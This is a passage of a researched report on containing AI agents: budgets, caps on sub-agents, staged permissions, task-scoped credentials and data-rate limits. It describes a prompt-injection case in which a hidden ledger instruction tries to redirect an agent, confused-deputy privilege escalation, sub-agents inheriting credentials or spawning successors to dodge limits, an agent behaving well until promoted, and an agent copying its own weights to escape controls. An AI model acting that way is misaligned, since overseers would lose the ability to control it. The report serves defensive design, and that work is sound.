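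Advance checks with large safety margins also reduce how many sub-agents can work at once. Khan's default method reserves about four to six times what calls actually cost. If a call costs $1 and the gateway reserves $5, a $50 budget lets only 10 of the 20 sub-agents work at once, even though all 20 calls would cost $20. The gateway releases the unused money when each call ends, so the excess reservation mostly causes delays and some early refusals. A more exact method brings the estimate close to the real cost but adds roughly one to two seconds to each call.

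Estimates can also be too low. Some models produce hidden reasoning before they answer, and providers charge for it even though the caller's output limit doesn't cover it. Khan recommends using the provider's controls as the main limit for those models.

A refund or payment request includes the amount, so a gateway can compare a $5,000 refund exactly with the remaining budget and, if it is too large, refuse it before any money moves. The difficulty of pricing model calls in advance is therefore a weak reason to let tools spend money without this check.

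### What the experiments found

Ye and Tan tested their contracts in four experiments. In the largest, one agent wrote code for 70 programming problems and another reviewed it. The limited version had a budget of 50,000 tokens and at most three rounds, and its prompts showed how much the agents had left. The unlimited version had no token budget and up to six rounds. With the limits, average usage fell from 34,606 tokens to 3,461, a 90% reduction, and the share of problems solved fell from 60% to 52.9%. The drop in success was not statistically significant, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss.

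The token budget probably contributed little to the saving. If even one of the 70 limited runs had reached 50,000 tokens, the variance in token use would have been about three times what Ye and Tan report. The saving must have come from the cap on rounds, a separate cap on model calls, or the prompts, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

A second experiment tested the rule for delegated budgets. Three agents researched, analysed and wrote up 50 topics, and the budgets handed out never exceeded the total. The software should guarantee this, since it checks the sum before handing out budgets. However, one agent used 56,000 tokens on a budget of 40,000 before the monitor stopped it. Ye and Tan count this as successful enforcement, but it also shows that an agent can exceed its budget by 40% when its usage is checked only afterwards.

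The other two experiments were smaller or less directly about overruns. In one, which used 24 emergency-communication tasks, limits cut token use by 23%, and one agent without limits got stuck evaluating its own work and never submitted an answer. In the other, agents solved 70% of 50 logic puzzles under the strictest settings and 86% under the loosest. The strict settings also turned off extended reasoning, so the difference can't be attributed entirely to the shorter time limit. Still, about a quarter of the strict runs timed out, which shows that limits also stop useful work.

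Khan compared the Rust software with Agent Contracts, as well as with other tools. The comparison took several attempts:

- At a cap of about half a cent, both systems refused every call, because Khan estimated that a single call would cost about six times the cap. Part of Agent Contracts crashed on every trial, so Khan enforced its limit with separate code.
- At a higher cap, Agent Contracts failed to run in all 90 trials because some of its settings had changed names. Khan reports this as a null result.
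- With a corrected test and a cap of two cents, both systems allowed one call and refused the next. A Python counter did the same.

The last attempt found no difference between the systems on one task at one cap, so it doesn't establish how they would compare with many sub-agents or a less predictable task. Khan also describes Agent Contracts as refusing calls in advance, while Ye and Tan describe a monitor that counts usage after each action. The result therefore gives little reason to think that Agent Contracts, run as Ye and Tan describe it, would stop an expensive first call.

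Neither study gave an agent a reason to get around its budget, and neither measured whether a person responded when a budget ran out. The studies support budgets as a way to contain mistakes and loops, but they don't show that budgets would contain an agent that tries to get around them.

### Overruns that users reported

Khan also searched for overruns outside the laboratory, in the public issue pages where users of 21 open-source agent projects report problems. The search used terms such as "runaway", "infinite loop" and "budget". Khan kept 110 of 167 candidate reports: 63 confirmed overruns, 28 gaps that maintainers acknowledged, 14 requests for budget features and 5 borderline cases.

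A second person independently labelled the reports as fixed bugs, unfixed bugs, acknowledged gaps or feature requests. Agreement was high, at 0.837 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. This supports the labelling but not the exact count of 63, because Khan used a slightly different grouping to reach it.

Agreement on the causes was only 0.44, so the breakdown by cause is a rough guide at best. Khan attributed 27 of the 110 reports to agents that kept retrying, 22 to costs that operators couldn't see properly, and 11 to work that spread across several agents. Khan attributed only 12 to software without an adequate budget feature, which suggests that adding one would leave many of the underlying faults in place, although a working budget would still have limited what those faults cost.

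Most losses in the catalogue are small or unstated. The largest is about $2,150, which one user reported as unintended spending. Another user reported spending $235 in four days when Claude Code got stuck in a loop while trying to shorten its conversation history.

Khan compiled the catalogue by searching for failures and makes clear that it doesn't measure how common overruns are. A second search, of 20 projects chosen by popularity, found relevant reports in 12, but only one person classified the reports. Khan also notes that no case in the main catalogue involved a budget that stopped an overrun before a user paid. This is to be expected, because people rarely file bug reports when they haven't lost money.

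### Limits on numbers and lifespans

Budgets limit what a group of agents can use, but operators may also want to limit the size of the group. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, examines replicating agent populations as one type of failure. A large population is harder to investigate and shut down, even if its members use few resources.

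Such a cap should count the whole tree of agents. The cap in OpenAI's API for running several agents counts children, grandchildren and deeper descendants together, and by default allows three to be active at once. Extra levels therefore don't raise the total that can run at once, whereas they can under OpenClaw's limit per parent. OpenAI's API sets no fixed limit on the tree's depth. For Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, *Subagents* lists separate settings for the number of open agents and the nesting depth, which default to six and one. At a depth of one, the main agent can start sub-agents but they can't start their own.

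GitHub's system for running agents on software projects lets each run assign only one new agent by default. GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls* gives the example of a workflow that starts three agents, each of which starts three more. Under the default limit, each generation adds only one agent, so the chain grows more slowly, but it can still continue.

GitHub's system ends an agent's job after 20 minutes by default, and an operator can set a date or a number of hours after which no new agent job may start. A job that starts just before this deadline could still run for another 20 minutes. The system also runs only one agent job at a time for each AI engine, and it ignores events created by its own automation account so that workflows don't endlessly trigger one another.

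GitHub's ten-second pause between agent assignments spreads out server load but is far too short for an engineer to investigate anything. GitHub also has an optional limit on how often each user can start a workflow, but it exempts anyone with permission to change the project's code unless the operator removes the exemption. An agent using such a person's account may therefore be exempt too.

Lifespans are useful because they don't depend on anyone noticing a problem. Expiring credentials work on the same principle. If an operator stops the main support agent but overlooks its 20 sub-agents, each with a 20-minute lifespan, they will all stop within 20 minutes, as long as they can't renew their time or start replacements. A sub-agent's time should run out no later than its parent's. Otherwise, each agent could start a successor in its last minute, and the chain could continue indefinitely.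 The software must also be able to interrupt an action, because a system that checks the time only between actions, as Ye and Tan's does, can't stop a long one before it finishes.

An operator who needs to stop everything sooner has to know which agents exist. The gateway can record which agent started which, and use that record to shut down every sub-agent. The gateway should block new agents first, so that the remaining sub-agents can't replace those already stopped. Neither Ye and Tan nor Khan tested whether a shutdown reaches every sub-agent, even though response time depends on it.

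Developers may not give these controls much thought. In *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers at IBM who build products with agents. Fourteen mentioned checking an agent's actions or results and nine mentioned access controls, but only three mentioned action timeouts. One of the three stopped the agent after too many rounds. Another stopped waiting for a tool that took too long to reply, which saves time but doesn't necessarily stop the agent.

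Some of the other 32 may have had timeouts without mentioning them. Lee and colleagues asked each developer about the controls for one risk that their team had tried to reduce, and a developer who chose data leaks would have had little reason to bring up a time limit. Ye and Tan also found timeouts in all eight agent frameworks they compared, so some developers may rely on a default they have never looked at. Twelve of the 35 developers described a conflict between reducing risk and keeping the agent useful. One said that the more they limited an agent's tools, the less valuable it became.

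## Granting permissions in stages

Staged grants are a compromise between limiting an agent's tools and keeping it useful. The agent starts with few permissions and gains more as evidence of good work builds up. Budgets and rate limits still control how much it does with each permission it has.

### Four stages for the support agent

Suppose the company grants refund permissions in four stages. To move up a stage, the agent has to meet a condition and wait a minimum time, and then a named employee has to sign off.

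| Stage | What the agent may do | Condition for moving up | Minimum wait | Expiry | Trigger for demotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read only | Read tickets and orders | Staff check 100 ticket summaries and find no serious error | 1 week | Access ends when the ticket closes | Tries to open unrelated records (access suspended) |
| Propose | Draft refunds that staff issue | Staff accept 300 drafts in a row unchanged | 2 weeks | Drafts lapse after a day | Drafts a refund to someone other than the customer |
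| Act with approval | Issue a refund once a person approves it | 300 requests in a row need no refusal or correction | 5 weeks | Each approval works once, within 10 minutes | Makes two wrong requests in a week |
| Act within caps | Issue refunds of up to $50 each and $500 a day; larger ones still need approval | Higher caps need new evidence | Set for each new cap | 30 days, unless renewed | Issues one wrong refund or tries to exceed a cap |

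The minimum wait matters because an agent can draft 300 refunds in an hour, before anyone knows whether they were right. If the finance team reconciles refunds once a month, a mistake may go unnoticed for a month. The company therefore waits five weeks before it removes the approval step.

Demotion should be faster than promotion, because leaving a permission with an unreliable agent is usually worse than withholding it from a reliable one for a few days. In *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), a framework for agents that earn autonomy, most promotions require both evidence of competence and a recorded human authorisation, and the agent can't promote itself. Demotion happens automatically when quality drops.

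The framework also gives each skill its own level. So does *The Agentic Company OS* (2026), where a sales agent might, within a single call, assess potential customers unsupervised but only draft contract terms. Agents can't edit the file that records their levels. The paper doesn't specify how good or bad results should change a level, but *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), a design for agents that repair computer networks, does. An agent moves up after staying above a threshold on every performance measure for a minimum period. If it fails too often on one category of incident, it moves down for that category alone.

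With a single threshold for both directions, an agent whose results hover around it would keep moving up and down. *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026) uses different thresholds for raising and lowering authority. Its simulation gives each agent a score,

0.5 × trust + 0.3 × stability − 0.2 × risk,

where each quantity runs from 0 to 1. An agent with perfect trust and stability but the highest possible risk scores 0.6. So does an agent with no risk, perfect stability and a trust of 0.6. An operator who saw only the score couldn't tell them apart.

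*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues against a single trust score for a similar reason. Earning permission to make small trades in a few easily sold assets shouldn't also let a trading agent borrow money, trade derivatives or transfer funds.

### Credentials for a single task

A stage sets the most an agent may do, but most tasks need less. The company can therefore issue a credential that covers only the current task and expires soon afterwards.

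*AgentCap* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes software that issues a signed token for each request it approves. In the paper's banking example, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and covers one payment. The agent must already hold a valid token for checking the balance, and the recipient must appear in a source the operator trusts, such as the user's instructions, rather than only in a document the agent has read.

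Credentials that expire quickly reduce the harm an agent can do before anyone responds. Under its original rate limit, the support agent could issue 395 refunds before its operators stopped it. If its credential expired after 10 minutes and it couldn't get another, it could issue only 70.

Renewing a credential could undo this protection. In Cloudflare's proposed design, described in Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, renewal can't extend the task's maximum lifetime or restore a permission that the system has removed. A stolen credential is also useless by itself, because it works only with a secret key that the software running the agent holds and the model never sees.

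*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) narrows approvals further by tying each one to the exact bytes that will run and letting the agent use it only once. An agent with approval for a $40 refund couldn't then change the amount to $400.

Companies rarely set permissions this finely for employees because nobody has time to change them for every task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that this is practical for agents because their tasks arrive as text, which software can use to work out the permissions needed. It adds that an agent can't misuse a credential the system never issued, however capable the agent is. But an agent could still misuse a credential it finds elsewhere, such as a password in a ticket.

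### Asking for more access during a task

Nobody can predict everything a task will need. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a developer who asks an agent to find out why a service keeps crashing. The agent has permission to read the code and run tests, but the crash happens only on the live system, and the evidence is in a log the agent isn't allowed to read.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI applications to tools, has a procedure for this. It calls permissions "scopes". Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out these steps:

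1. The agent's software tries an action that its current token doesn't cover. The tool's server refuses and names the scopes that the action needs.
2. The software combines those scopes with the ones it requested before and asks for a new token covering them all.
3. An authorisation server, which issues the tokens, asks the user for approval if necessary.
4. The software tries the action again and gives up after a few failures.

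Permissions therefore accumulate during a task. The specification sets no minimum wait between requests, no daily cap on new scopes and no rule for reducing an agent's permissions. If the user approves at once, the agent can go from reading files to changing them within seconds. An operator who wants permissions to grow more slowly has to build that limit into the authorisation server, whose implementation the specification leaves to whoever runs it.

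Model Context Protocol's security guidance recommends starting with low-risk scopes, such as reading, and adding others when the agent first needs them. But it also lets a server request scopes that the agent may need soon. This interrupts the user less often, but it can give the agent permissions before it needs them. If the server's first refusal doesn't list any scopes, the software requests every scope on the server's published list. Under the specification, that list should cover only basic functions, though the guidance warns about servers that publish all their scopes.

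Many agents never go through this procedure, because authorisation is optional in MCP. Tools that run on the same machine as the agent and communicate with it directly are supposed to get their credentials from the local environment instead.

A cap on new permissions per day would limit how fast they accumulate. Suppose the support agent and all its sub-agents may together gain one new permission a day, and each permission lasts a week. By Little's law, they would hold about seven on average. If permissions never expired, the agents would have 30 after a month. The cap would also give an engineer a day to examine each addition. However, an administrator's key would count the same as permission to read one more folder, so the company would need a separate rule for permissions that can do a lot of harm.

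Attackers can exploit requests for more access. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* warns that when an agent can revise its permissions in response to what it finds, untrusted data can influence the revision. In the debugging example, an attacker could write in the log that the agent needs the customer database.

Silverlock's design avoids this by never widening a task's permissions while it runs. The company defines a template for each kind of task, and the agent gets only what the template, the person who started the task and the owners of the data all allow. Anything more requires a new task with its own authorisation. Before the agent receives protected data, a mechanism called the Trust Ratchet removes some of its permissions, and every checkpoint must confirm the change.

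In Silverlock's example, an agent compares a payment processor's report with a company's ledgers. The agent can contact the processor's support desk at first, but it loses that permission before it receives the report. When a hidden instruction in a ledger tells it to send the account history to the support desk, the software blocks the message.

In this design, a review of past activity can also suggest wider or narrower templates for future tasks. Silverlock cautions that repeated refusals are weak evidence that a template is too narrow, because an attacker can keep trying a forbidden action until it looks routine. Cloudflare sells products of this kind, and Silverlock reports no tests of the design. Silverlock also leaves open how to handle an agent that serves several people with different permissions.

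### Autonomy levels and certificates

Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the user's role:

1. As an operator, the user runs the work and calls on the agent for help.
2. As a collaborator, the user shares the planning and the work with the agent.
3. As a consultant, the user gives advice and feedback while the agent leads.
4. As an approver, the user signs off on important actions and helps when the agent is stuck.
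5. As an observer, the user can only watch or switch the agent off.

They distinguish autonomy from what an agent can do. An agent that runs a calculator all day without supervision has a lot of autonomy but can't do much harm. One with dozens of tools that asks before using any of them has much less autonomy but could do far more. Choosing a level of autonomy therefore doesn't settle which permissions the agent should have.

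Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit the agent with an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent stays at or below that level, and the body would run its own private tests. A certificate would apply only to a particular model, set of prompts and tools, and working environment. If any of these changed, the developer would have to renew it, though a minor update could go through faster.

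One proposed way to find an agent's level of autonomy is to let it attempt tasks alone, then gradually add help from a user until it succeeds often enough. This measures how much help the agent needs to complete tasks, which may differ from how much supervision it needs to be safe. A customer support agent could process every refund without help and still pay fraudsters, so the test would have to count avoiding harm as part of success.

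A companion report on managing agents, published with the 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, suggests that developers relax approval requirements as performance data shows an agent to be reliable. The report acknowledges that its controls are for agents that malfunction or are misused or compromised, and don't address agents that competently pursue the wrong goals. This is a serious gap in any scheme based on past performance, because such an agent might behave well to gain more autonomy.

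### What a clean record proves

Suppose an agent fails on a share p of its runs, and each run is independent of the others. The chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 clean runs, the bound is about 1%. An agent that failed 1% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure.

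A failure rate of 1% may be too high, since at five refunds a minute it means three wrong refunds an hour. To support a rate of 1 in 10,000, the company would need 30,000 runs without a failure, which would take 500 hours to check at one minute each. Collecting that many runs is practical for refunds that the company can recover, but much harder for rare actions such as restoring a database, which an agent may perform only a few times a year.

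The calculation also assumes that someone notices every failure. If reviewers catch only half of the wrong refunds, 300 runs with no detected errors support an upper bound of about 2% on the failure rate. The runs must be independent as well. If the 300 tickets came from ten product faults and the agent handled every ticket about a given fault in the same way, the company has only ten independent trials. The upper bound is then about 26% (3/n slightly overstates it when n is this small).

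Promoting only the agents that pass can also mislead a company, because some may pass by luck. If 100 agents each fail 1% of the time, about five will have a clean record after 300 runs, and they will be no better than the rest. A single agent can pass by luck too if the company resets its count of clean runs after each failure and lets it try again.

A long record on one task is weak evidence of how an agent will do on another. Reading 300 tickets correctly doesn't show that an agent can issue refunds, and 300 correct refunds under $50 don't show that it would handle a $5,000 claim well. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* therefore requires an agent to qualify again whenever a promotion would permit a significant action that its old permissions did not. Removing the requirement for human approval also changes the task. If staff stopped ten bad refunds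 during the approval stage, customers received only correct ones, but the agent would have made ten mistakes on its own. The company should judge the agent by its original requests, before any corrections by staff.

A model update raises a similar problem, because the new model may fail where the old one didn't. The safest response is to restart the count. But if the company updates the model every month and the third stage takes at least five weeks, the agent will never reach the fourth. The company could keep the old model in use while the new one drafts refunds alongside it, or accept a weaker test for small updates.

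The hardest case is an agent that behaves differently when more is at stake, because the 3/n rule assumes that the failure rate stays the same after promotion. If an agent behaves well only until it can move large sums, 30,000 clean runs before that point are no evidence of what it will do afterwards. This can happen even if the agent isn't scheming. Attackers have more reason to target an agent once it can pay them, so it may face hidden instructions that it never encountered while it could only read. The company therefore needs tight caps even after a long clean record. With a cap of $500, the company can lose at most that much each day until someone notices a sudden change in behaviour.

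### Combined and inherited permissions

Permissions that are safe separately may be dangerous in combination. For example, an agent that can both read customer records and email people outside the company can send the records to a stranger, which it couldn't do by itself with only one of those permissions. A company that approves each permission separately may never consider them together.

Checking combinations of permissions quickly becomes a lot of work, since twenty permissions make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao automated the check for pairs. In a customer-service system with eight permissions, their rules prohibited six of the 28 pairs. The check also showed that the agent could never get permission to delete a customer, because the requirements for that permission conflicted with the prohibited pairs. To prohibit a larger group, their software prohibits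 every pair within it, so it may block harmless combinations.

A check that examines one agent at a time can fail if the permissions are split between two sub-agents. One sub-agent could read the records and pass them to the other, which then emails them. Silverlock's design addresses this by removing permissions from the whole task, including all its sub-agents, when any part of it receives protected data.

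A sub-agent can also skip stages by inheriting its parent's credentials. Suppose the support agent spends two months reaching the final stage, then starts a sub-agent with different instructions and perhaps a cheaper model. If the sub-agent inherits its credentials, it can issue refunds without a single supervised run. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's system lets an agent pass on a permission only if the action and resource stay the same, the budget and lifetime don't increase, and the number of times it can be passed on again decreases. This stops a sub-agent from gaining more than its parent had, but doesn't require it to go through the stages itself. The company also still needs a budget that all the sub-agents share.

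*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes separate permissions that control what an agent may pass on. It points out that an agent may be good at a task but unable to judge whether another agent can be trusted with it. The support agent could then be allowed to issue refunds but not to let other agents issue them.

An agent at a low stage can also get a more privileged agent to act for it. Security researchers call this a confused deputy attack, because the second agent uses its own valid permissions for an agent that lacks them. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) reports successful attacks of this kind and proposes SEAgent, which enforces fixed security rules that individual agents can't override.

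### Tests of systems that control privileges

Without strong controls, agents often misuse their permissions when attackers hide instructions in material the agents read. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) tested four models on 500 attacks each in two types of agent. On average, the attacks succeeded 90.55% of the time in agents that chose one step at a time and 79.05% in agents that planned ahead. The researchers crafted these attacks carefully, so the rates don't indicate how often agents fail in ordinary use.

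Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested their system on two standard sets of such attacks, AgentDojo (949 attacked tasks) and InjecAgent (1,054). The table compares agents without and with the system. The last column gives the change in tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Test and model | Successful attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Change without attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% → 5.09% | 73.61% → 74.88% | −3.1 points |
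| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% → 0% | 75.68% → 75.04% | −7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% → 8.63% | 74.10% → 62.24% | −11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% → 0% | 72.96% → 65.37% | −5.9 points |

The protection is substantial, but how much it reduces task completion varies widely. Progent, which has the model write its own permission rules for each task, completed fewer AgentDojo tasks with GPT-4o, finishing 59.64% of them under attack. Its rules often blocked legitimate actions that the model hadn't predicted.

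By the 3/n rule, no successes in 949 attacks would put an upper limit of about 0.3% on the true success rate, but only if the attacks were independent and future attackers used similar ones. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran each test only once. They also wrote the rules by hand for the tools and tasks in the tests, although they fixed the rules before running them. A company with hundreds of changing tools would probably write less complete rules. Some attacks succeeded against GPT-4o because the rules didn't check an important detail, such as a value that the attacker could choose.

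A smaller test suggests that expiry times and budgets aren't enough by themselves. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's full system blocked all three malicious calls in one scenario and still completed the intended work. A version with only an expiry time and a call budget let eight calls through before the budget ran out.

Other systems show a similar pattern. Jing's design reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 98.3% to 7.7% but wrongly refused 11.1% of legitimate actions. If the support agent made 200 legitimate requests a day, staff would have about 22 wrong refusals to sort out, which could add to approval fatigue. SEAgent completed as many tasks as an unprotected agent, whereas IsolateGPT, an earlier system, completed up to 34% fewer. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) finds no agreed way to evaluate such systems and recommends measuring wrong refusals,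 delays and the burden on users as well as attacks.

These results provide little evidence about promotion and demotion. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's system does adjust an agent's privileges while the agent runs, using a trust score that starts at 0.8. A suspicious action or a refused request cuts the score by 30%, and each normal action raises it by 1% of the gap between the score and 1. Three suspicious actions in a row take the score from 0.8 to 0.56, 0.392 and then 0.274. The agent loses permission to make changes after the second and all its permissions after the third. But the attack tests measured the whole system, so they don't show how much the trust score contributed.

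Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao also tried 23 settings for the score. The system always cut off an agent that kept misbehaving, after one to ten suspicious actions, and it never blocked the legitimate request in each trial. One such request per trial is too few to show how often the score would demote a reliable agent by mistake.

The score also recovers with each normal action, no matter how quickly the agent acts. After one suspicious action, an agent needs 79 normal ones to get from 0.56 back to 0.8, the level the banking example requires for sending money. That takes about 16 minutes at 5 actions a minute, but an agent that reads one ticket a second could do it in 79 seconds. A minimum wait before any permission returns would give the operators time to investigate.

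## Physical limits compared with software controls

Rate limits, budgets and staged permissions usually depend on software, so an agent that can change the software or exploit a flaw in it can escape the limit. Some operators therefore rely on hardware as well. Operators can judge how physical a limit is by asking whether exceeding it would require changing a setting, a program or a piece of equipment.

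### From a rule in a prompt to a delivery date

| Limit | What would have to change |
|---|---|
| A prompt that tells the agent to issue at most 5 refunds a minute | Nothing, since the model can simply ignore or misread it |
| A gateway that refuses the sixth refund | A setting, or nothing if the gateway's program has a flaw |
| A cloud provider's quota of 20 servers | A setting at the provider, which may raise it on request |
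| A network card with firmware that holds it to 10 megabits a second | A firmware setting, or the firmware itself |
| A cable that can carry 1 gigabit a second | The cable, or someone could add a second one |
| A room with 64 processors | The equipment, because someone has to install more |
| A three-month wait for new processors | The manufacturer's production or shipping |

Many limits that people call physical are software settings on physical devices. For example, a network card might be able to carry 10 gigabits a second, but its firmware, the software stored in the card to operate it, holds it to 10 megabits. Anyone with the right password can make that card a thousand times faster. The limit works like a physical one only for an agent that can't access the setting.

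Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that Nvidia's H100 chip already has counters that track how much computing it does, which regulators could adapt to enforce a cap. But Ansari considers this the weakest of three designs against someone trying to cheat, because firmware can access the counters and Nvidia designed them for debugging.

Even the limits at the bottom of the table each apply to only one location. An agent in a room with 64 processors can run only what those processors can handle, but with a cloud credential it can rent more elsewhere. It could also switch to a smaller model and run more copies on the same 64 processors.

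### Copying two terabytes

Speed limits on outgoing data help protect a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own computers, without the developer's gateways, budgets or permission controls. An agent that sent its own model's weights to an outside server could escape those controls too.

Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes, or 16 × 10¹² bits. The copying time is the number of bits divided by the speed of the connection:

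16 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁹ = 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours, at 1 gigabit a second

16 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁷ = 1,600,000 seconds, or about 18.5 days, at 10 megabits a second

If the developer takes a day to notice the copying and cut the connection, the faster link will have transmitted the whole model almost 20 hours before the cutoff. The slower link will have transmitted 108 gigabytes, or 5.4% of the weights. At about 185 megabits a second, the copy would finish just as the developer cut the connection, so the limit has to be well below that.

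*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes the defender has the same chance p of detecting the theft each day, rather than a single response time. A copy that takes n days then succeeds with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 5%, the 4.4-hour copy succeeds 99% of the time and the 18.5-day copy 39%. A slow connection therefore gives little protection if the defender is unlikely to detect the theft.

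Brown and colleagues also report that attackers could compress weights by a factor of 16 to 100 with little loss of quality. At 10 megabits a second, that would cut the copying time from 18.5 days to between 4.4 and 28 hours. They tested the 16-fold figure on a small model, and their case for greater compression of large models is more tentative. A cautious developer should still base the limit on the compressed size. Keeping the full 18.5 days would require a limit of 0.1 to 0.6 megabits a second.

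The limit also has to leave enough bandwidth to serve customers. Brown and colleagues assume that the average user of a text service receives 5,000 words a day, which is about 30 kilobytes. If traffic were spread evenly through the day, 10 megabits a second would be enough for 3.6 million users, and 0.1 megabits a second would be enough for 36,000. Images, speech and video need far more bandwidth than text.

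This competition for bandwidth can help the defender. An attacker who used all 10 megabits would leave nothing for customers, who would soon complain. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, an online essay, suggests that needing to control a large share of the outgoing bandwidth could substantially hinder an attacker even if the limit is too high to prevent theft. Using only a tenth of the connection would be less noticeable, but the uncompressed copy would take 185 days.

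Limiting how fast each server can send data isn't enough to protect a model's weights. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an attacker who takes a ten-thousandth of the weights from each of 10,000 servers. If every server could send 10 megabits a second, together they could send all 2 terabytes of weights in 160 seconds. The developer needs to limit the total rate at the point where all the traffic leaves.

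### Limits on outgoing data in practice

Anthropic reports in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it limits how quickly data can leave the computing environments that hold its model weights. It calls these controls preliminary and more experimental than its other security measures. It doesn't publish the maximum speed or specify whether hardware or software enforces the limit.

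Anthropic expects to lower the limits over time until an attacker would find it very difficult to copy the weights before being detected, even after compromising a large part of the company's systems. It says introducing the limits has already helped detection and response, because staff had to work out how data was leaving its systems. This is the company's own assessment, and it isn't evidence that the limits have stopped a theft.

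RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) explains why weights suit this kind of protection. They are large, and most people and programs that use them don't need to read all of them. A model's architecture, or structural design, is much smaller, and an engineer can memorize it. A later RAND report similarly notes that the insights behind AI algorithms can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. At 10 megabits a second, a one-megabyte design document can be sent in less than a second.

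Disconnecting the weights from outside networks entirely would provide stronger protection, and Anthropic says this may eventually be necessary. RAND points out that this is difficult because customers usually expect to reach these models online.

A very low limit on outgoing data might be a compromise. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than that, whatever method they used. It proposes keeping the most capable model behind a strict limit and letting it send only yes-or-no answers to a weaker model, which writes the reply to the customer.

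In tests, a small model asked a stronger one ten yes-or-no questions about each problem. On very hard exam problems that the small model had got wrong and a stronger model could answer, it then solved 7.9%, compared with 6.5% when it answered its own ten questions. The stronger model had also seen the correct answers, which it wouldn't in ordinary use. A limit of ten bits per problem would therefore protect the weights very well, but customers would lose most of the benefit of the better model.

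### Limits between and inside AI chips

Other proposals would slow communication between AI chips. Developers currently train large models on thousands of chips that exchange data constantly, so slow links between groups of chips would make the groups harder to combine. The proposals are mainly meant to stop people from training powerful models without permission. In principle, they could also stop an agent from combining chips it had gained access to separately into a large cluster.

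*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests letting an approved group of chips communicate at full speed while drastically limiting their links to any others. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes one way to do this, using network equipment with a physical switch that an inspector could check by looking at it. The switch would let a group of chips communicate either at a normal speed, such as 400 gigabits a second, or at perhaps 1 megabit a second. Copying 2 terabytes would take 40 seconds at the higher speed and 185 days at the lower.

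A limit that hinders training may do almost nothing to prevent theft. Ansari describes a proposal to limit communication outside an approved group to less than 1 gigabyte per second. At just under that speed, an attacker could still copy 2 terabytes in a little over half an hour.

None of these limits on communication between chips is in use. Ansari rates limits built into the chips as speculative and limits on a data centre's equipment as achievable in the near term. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also expects data-centre limits to be faster to introduce because they don't require new chips. However, they depend on continued oversight of the building. Both works warn that newer training methods need less communication. According to Ansari, startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Frontier models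 are far larger, but such training still weakens the case for spending years on special chips.

Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, propose a limit inside the chip. When a trusted authority sends a signal, the chip would reduce the memory resources available to the model it is running. In simulations of an Nvidia A100, some of these cuts reduced its speed by about 80%. The chip settled at its new speed in at most 80,000 clock cycles, or less than a tenth of a millisecond at a billion cycles a second.

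Slowing the chip's shared cache, a small store of frequently used data, made the model much slower at writing answers but hardly affected how fast it read prompts. Shrinking the cache mainly slowed its reading of prompts. An operator would therefore need to do both to slow the model at both tasks. Each chip would still run at about a fifth of its normal speed, so an agent with access to five slowed chips might do almost as much work as it could on one normal chip.

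Ma and colleagues argue that software can't bypass their limit, but they assume that attackers can't alter the chip and that the signal stays secure. They also leave open how anyone would detect that a model needs slowing down.

### Robots and reactors

Engineers already limit the speed of machines to protect people. ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, sets a reduced speed of at most 250 millimetres a second for manual control, such as when a person teaches the robot a new movement. If that person takes a second to react, the arm moves at most 25 centimetres in that time, compared with 2 metres at a speed of 2 metres a second. The person also has to hold a switch in position, and the robot stops if they let go.

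The robot's motors can drive it faster, and do so in automatic operation, so the reduced speed is a control setting. It protects people because the controls enforce it whenever someone is close enough to need it, and because that person is already watching the robot with a switch in hand. Neither protection applies to an engineer who is asleep when an agent starts copying files.

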